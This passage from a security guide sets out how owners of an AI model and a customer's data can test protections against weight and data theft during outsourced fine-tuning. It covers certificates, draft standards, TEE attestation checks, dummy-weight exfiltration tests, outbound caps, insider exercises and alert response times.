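| Liability cap | A different fingerprint in each copy of the weights, to show which one leaked | The value of what the owner lost |
| Indemnity | Different planted records in each person's share of the text, to trace a leak | Whether the party at fault will be able to pay |

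## Testing the arrangement before and during the work

A supplier that wants to show it can protect a client's files will usually offer a certificate. Certificates are useful evidence of ordinary good practice, such as patching software and closing former employees' accounts. The five below range from common commercial audits to approval for classified work:

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | What it leaves open |
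|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether a company's controls meet an accounting body's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, confidentiality | Whether any of those controls protects a weight file |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working process for finding and managing security risks | Whether that process covers checkpoints and adapters |
| FedRAMP High | A cloud service for the US government's most sensitive unclassified data | How fast a file the size of a model could leave |
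| DoD Impact Level 6 | A cloud service for US military data classified up to secret | The same |
| ICD 705 | A room for secret intelligence: its walls, locks, alarms, soundproofing and radio emissions | What people and programs do inside the room |

A company chooses which of its systems a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 assessor looks at, so a certificate for its head office is no evidence about its tuning machines. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If the host builds an enclave for an 84-day job, the job will probably end before an auditor can finish a Type 2 report on the enclave.

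The government schemes are stricter, but they don't settle the question either. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their full SL5 standard on Impact Level 6, which already incorporates FedRAMP High, so they evidently consider that level only a starting point for the most valuable weights. Their draft also lets a company's own chief security officer approve a room built to ICD 705's rules, in which case a client would have only the company's word that the room had passed.

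### Standards written for AI are still drafts

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST, the US standards agency, with the needs of data centres that train leading AI models. It found that the standards work well for their intended systems but weren't designed for AI training. They don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data, and they don't sufficiently cover access to the systems that store checkpoints. They also rely on inspecting traffic at a few points on the network. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between AI chips, where those inspection points don't exist and the volume may be too great for ordinary monitoring.

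The analysis covers data centres with a single owner and a single user, so it doesn't address outside staff. A small tuning job may run on one server but still leave thousands of files, so the gap on checkpoints probably matters more for it than the gap on traffic. The foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems, adding rules for AI, and preparing a response plan specifically for weight theft.

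NIST is writing such additions, which it calls overlays. In January 2026 it outlined one for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants (NIST, 2026). The outline includes a control against exfiltration but applies it only once the model is in use or under maintenance, on the assumption that ordinary IT measures may prevent losses during training. That assumption is risky for outsourced tuning because outside staff are present during training. The outline lists penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, only as a possible addition.

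NIST planned to release a full draft by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027. It renamed the project in October, but the project's website, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only a concept paper and the January outline. A separate NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the computers in AI data centres and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to other work. For now, owners have to test the arrangement directly to find out whether their weights are safe.

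### Checking attestation against an independent build

If the job uses a TEE, the owners should test whether their check of the attestation report would catch a substitute program. Each owner, or an expert it trusts, should build the program from source on its own machine and confirm that the hash matches the one the chip reports. The key server should then release a test key to that program, but refuse it if the program has one changed line, the report is from the day before, or the chip lacks the latest security update. The refusals are more informative than the release, because a key server that approves everything would also approve the right program.

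A common mistake is to compare the chip's report with a hash that the host supplied. The two will match even if the host has changed the program, as long as it changed the hash too. Computing the hash from an independent build of the program avoids this, but only if the same source code always produces an identical file, which ordinary build tools don't guarantee.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that shows how hard it is to verify a TEE independently. Outside evaluators tested a secret Google model inside a TEE on Google's cloud. The source code of the TEE's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because the process uses private signing keys. Google's service signed and verified the attestation report, and some of the model's code stayed hidden because opening it to inspection was too hard. The evaluators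 knew about the hidden code and accepted it. That may be reasonable between partners, but a client that wants protection from its host would have to rely on that host for part of the check. Every such test also requires trusting the chip maker, because nobody else can rebuild the lowest layer of the chip's software.

A review of WhatsApp's AI features found real examples of false passes. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, uses TEEs to summarise private messages without being able to read them. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that a 12-week review found 28 issues, eight of them serious. One serious issue was that nothing showed whether an attestation report was recent. An attacker could have reused an old report to impersonate a secure server indefinitely, according to a summary on thenote.app. The system also accepted the chips' own claims about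 their security updates without checking them against certificates. Meta fixed the problems before launch, CyberInsider reports.

An owner that buys its own AI chips can test them before accepting delivery. Thiergart and colleagues ask for tests on a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned code.

### Moving dummy weights across the boundary

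The SL5 draft requires regular exfiltration tests but lets each organisation decide how often. The safest test file is a dummy model with the same architecture as the real one and random numbers for weights. It has the right size and format but is worthless if it leaks. A file full of zeros would be a poor substitute, because compression could shrink it to almost nothing.

Testers put the 35 GB dummy on the weight machines and try to get it out by every route they can find. Under the enclave plan, the only open route is the 1 kbit/s connection, which can carry 10.8 MB a day, or 0.03% of the dummy. The boundary passes if no more than that gets out through the connection and nothing gets out through removable drives, backups, the log server or the maintenance network. The maintenance network, which is easy to forget, connects small controllers that let administrators restart and repair servers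 remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster.

Sometimes a test transfer fails for a reason unrelated to security, such as a full disk or a mistyped address, and the testers mistakenly record a pass. They can rule this out by first making the same transfer between two machines where the rules allow it. The boundary may also have blocked the dummy file only because of its name or size, so the testers should vary both.

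The customer's text needs its own test, because the outbound cap barely protects it. Testers put a few hundred invented customer records on the second group of machines, which hold the real text, and try to copy those records to a laptop. The arrangement passes if the laptop receives only a picture of the screen, with no files and no text that someone could copy and paste. Someone could still photograph the screen, so a pass covers only copying by computer.

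### Measuring the outbound cap

To measure the cap, testers send as much data as they can from inside the enclave and count what arrives on a meter that the enclave's administrators don't control. The meter should count every bit on every connection, including the addresses and other labels that networks add to each message. If the cap is 1 kbit/s, no more than 450 KB should arrive in any hour. The cap should also survive a restart, a power cut and an attempt by an administrator to raise it.

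A short measurement can miss an exception. Suppose that the host lifts the cap for five minutes each night to copy backups over a 1 Gbit/s line. In that time the line can carry

300 seconds × 1 Gbit/s = 300 Gbit = 37.5 GB

which is more than the whole four-bit model. A one-hour test at a random time of day would have less than a 5% chance of overlapping with those five minutes. The first measurement should therefore run for at least a week, to catch weekly exceptions as well, and the meter should stay in place for the rest of the job.

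### Exercises with a supplier's account

In a staged insider exercise, a tester receives the same access as one of the outside engineers and tries to misuse it. For strategically important AI systems, Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military hackers run quarterly exercises that include tests with insider credentials. He argues that commercial testers can't replicate the most advanced state techniques. A tuning client can't order such an exercise, but it doesn't need one to find out whether an ordinary engineer could steal the model. The client would also need a different schedule, since an 84-day job could fall entirely between two quarterly exercises.

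The tester can stage incidents based on the risk categories by Hurel and colleagues. For credential compromise, the tester logs in with an engineer's password from an unapproved laptop. For access persistence, the supplier reports that an engineer has left, and an hour later the tester tries her login, tokens and any scheduled programs. For accidental exposure, the tester leaves a folder of invented records open and waits to see whether anyone notices. To imitate a thief, the tester asks for emergency access to the weights with a plausible but false reason. The arrangement passes if the second person checks the reason and refuses, and if the account can't reach anything outside the engineer's current task.

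These exercises often produce a false pass because the security team creates a new account for the tester. A new account has only the permissions in the plan, while a real engineer's account may have gained others since. The supplier should create the test account through its usual process at the start of the job, and the owner should then make the same changes to it as to the real accounts. The test account must also be closed at the end so that it does not become a dormant account, which the test is meant to find.

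The supplier has to agree to the exercises in the contract, and two or three people on each side should know the dates so that nobody calls the police or accuses an honest engineer. A tester can play every part. Offering a real engineer a fake bribe would reveal little about the safeguards and could damage her goodwill toward the owner.

### Whether an alert reaches a person in time

A log can record a theft without anyone noticing, so the alerts need to be tested too. A tester triggers one of the fixed rules, for example by trying to open the weight file from an engineer's account, and someone times how long it takes for a person to suspend the account. The timing should run until the suspension, because an automatic alert email doesn't block the account.

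The response time needed depends on how much data could leave before someone acts. ICD 705 gives guards five minutes to respond to an alarm where secret material lies in the open and 15 minutes where it is in approved locked containers. Over an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection, the four-bit model could be copied out in four minutes and 40 seconds, so even the five-minute limit would be too slow. With the connection capped at 1 kbit/s, only about 113 KB could leave in 15 minutes, which is a negligible part of the model but could hold 56 customer records of 2,000 characters each. The cap therefore gives people time to protect the weights, but protecting the text still requires a quick response.

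The usual mistake is to run the test on a weekday morning. If the reviewers work 40 hours a week, nobody reads the alerts during the other 128 hours, or 76% of the week. At least one test should take place at night and another at a weekend, and the person on duty should not be warned.

### Published trials of enclaves

The most relevant published trials gave outside evaluators access to a model without letting them copy it. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used a TEE on an Nvidia H100 chip to test GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of biology questions. The developer and the evaluator both reviewed and approved the code before it ran. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone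 on one call, and the machines ran for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot examined whether the partners trusted the system and how much effort it took, but didn't test whether the system could resist an attack. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither the model nor the data was secret.

The Google pilot was the first to use real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before, covering subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The pilot hid the prompts and answers from Google and the weights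 from the evaluators.

Trask and colleagues also designed a tool to let each side keep some of its code secret. It checks whether the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, they couldn't apply the check to all of Google's code, and legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot is good evidence that a large developer's lawyers and security staff would allow a commercial model in such a system. It is much weaker evidence that the system would prevent theft, because the published account describes no attempt to break in.

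Other work is at an earlier stage. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells TEE services, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let auditors examine a model's activations while restricting and monitoring what the auditors export. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* sets out a research programme that covers weight theft, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends detailed designs and prototypes for sites that run finished models.

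None of these trials covers fine-tuning, which is harder to test because its output is harder to inspect. An evaluation can return a table of scores that a person can read in a minute, but nobody can check an adapter for hidden customer records by reading it. The closest evidence comes from research prototypes such as DLBox and INTCC, whose own designers tested them, and from Moreau's consultancy project, for which no break-in results are public.

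Outside reviews of how AI developers protect their weights are also hard to find. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, but this is not based on an inspection. RAND has outlined ways to organise such inspections, including an industry consortium that would certify companies.

### What a passed test proves

A sceptic can answer every good result by pointing out that the testers may simply not have been skilled enough. The statistics partly support the sceptic. If a safeguard fails against a share p of attempts, the chance that it survives n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes and no failures, the largest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

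p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten tests pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and it takes about 60 passes without a failure to bring that upper limit below 5%. These limits apply only to attackers who try the same things as the testers.

Comparing two teams gives some idea of what both have missed. Before WhatsApp's AI system launched, NCC Group (2025) also reviewed it, mainly by reading the source code. The review took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider. NCC Group listed 21 issues and Trail of Bits 28, as heise online's *Writing Help* reports. If two teams work independently and find a and b flaws, of which m are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

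N = a × b ÷ m

If the two lists had 14 issues in common, the estimated total would be 42, and the teams would have missed seven. If they had only seven in common, the estimated total would be 84, and the teams would have missed half. Both overlaps are invented for illustration. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so the true total is probably higher.

The sceptic's argument is weaker when a test measures a physical limit, because even a brilliant attacker can't exceed the outbound cap. The attacker would have to get the weights or data out another way, so the owner can concentrate on checking drives, forgotten connections and people.

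Layered safeguards also let the owner test whether each safeguard holds after the previous one has failed, a narrower question than whether anyone could break in. The owner can give the testers an engineer's account, then an administrator's, then full control of one machine that holds the weights, and check each time what they can remove. This works only if the safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each failed against a tenth of attempts, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But if one administrator can switch off all three, bribing that person defeats them all.

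Tests need repeating because the arrangement can change during the work. An update may reopen a port, or an employee rushing to meet a deadline may add a permission. A test result from before the job is weak evidence of how secure the arrangement is on day 60, so the owner should repeat the relevant test after each significant change.

### An acceptance check for the 12 engineers

The owner of the 70-billion-parameter model should finish the first round before the real weights and text arrive, using the dummy model and invented records. The people who built a safeguard shouldn't be the ones who test it. The customer can run the checks on its text, and an outside firm can run the exercises. The time limits below are suggestions:

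| Check | Accept if | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | The scope covers the machines and rooms for this job | If the work moves |
| Trial run | The engineers can tune a small public model without asking for extra access | – |
| Outbound cap | No more than 450 KB leaves in any hour for a week, including after a restart | Continuously |
| Dummy weights | Nothing leaves by drive, backup, log server or maintenance network | After any network change |
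| Invented records | No file or copyable text reaches a laptop | After any change to the screen link |
| Supplier's account | It can't open the weights, sign code or approve its own request | Weeks 4 and 8 |
| Departed engineer | Login, tokens and scheduled programs all fail within an hour | Whenever someone leaves, and on day 84 |
| Alerts | A person suspends the account within 15 minutes in three tests, one at night and one at a weekend | Weeks 4 and 8 |
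| Logs | The customer notices when a tester deletes an entry | Week 4 |
| TEE, if the job uses one | The hash matches the customer's own build, and the key server refuses an altered program, an old report and an outdated chip | For each new version |
| Deletion | A test checkpoint and its backup are unreadable after the owner destroys the key | Day 84 |
| Adapter | Attempts to extract planted records fail | Before anyone outside the project can use it |

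If the cap, the dummy weights or the supplier's account fails, the real weights should stay out until the owner has fixed the problem and repeated the test. If the invented records reach a laptop or the alerts go unanswered, the customer should hold back its text, but the engineers can start work on invented examples. The two owners may accept a smaller failure, as AVERI did with the code it couldn't inspect, but they should write down what failed, who accepted it and until when, so that a temporary exception doesn't last until day 84.
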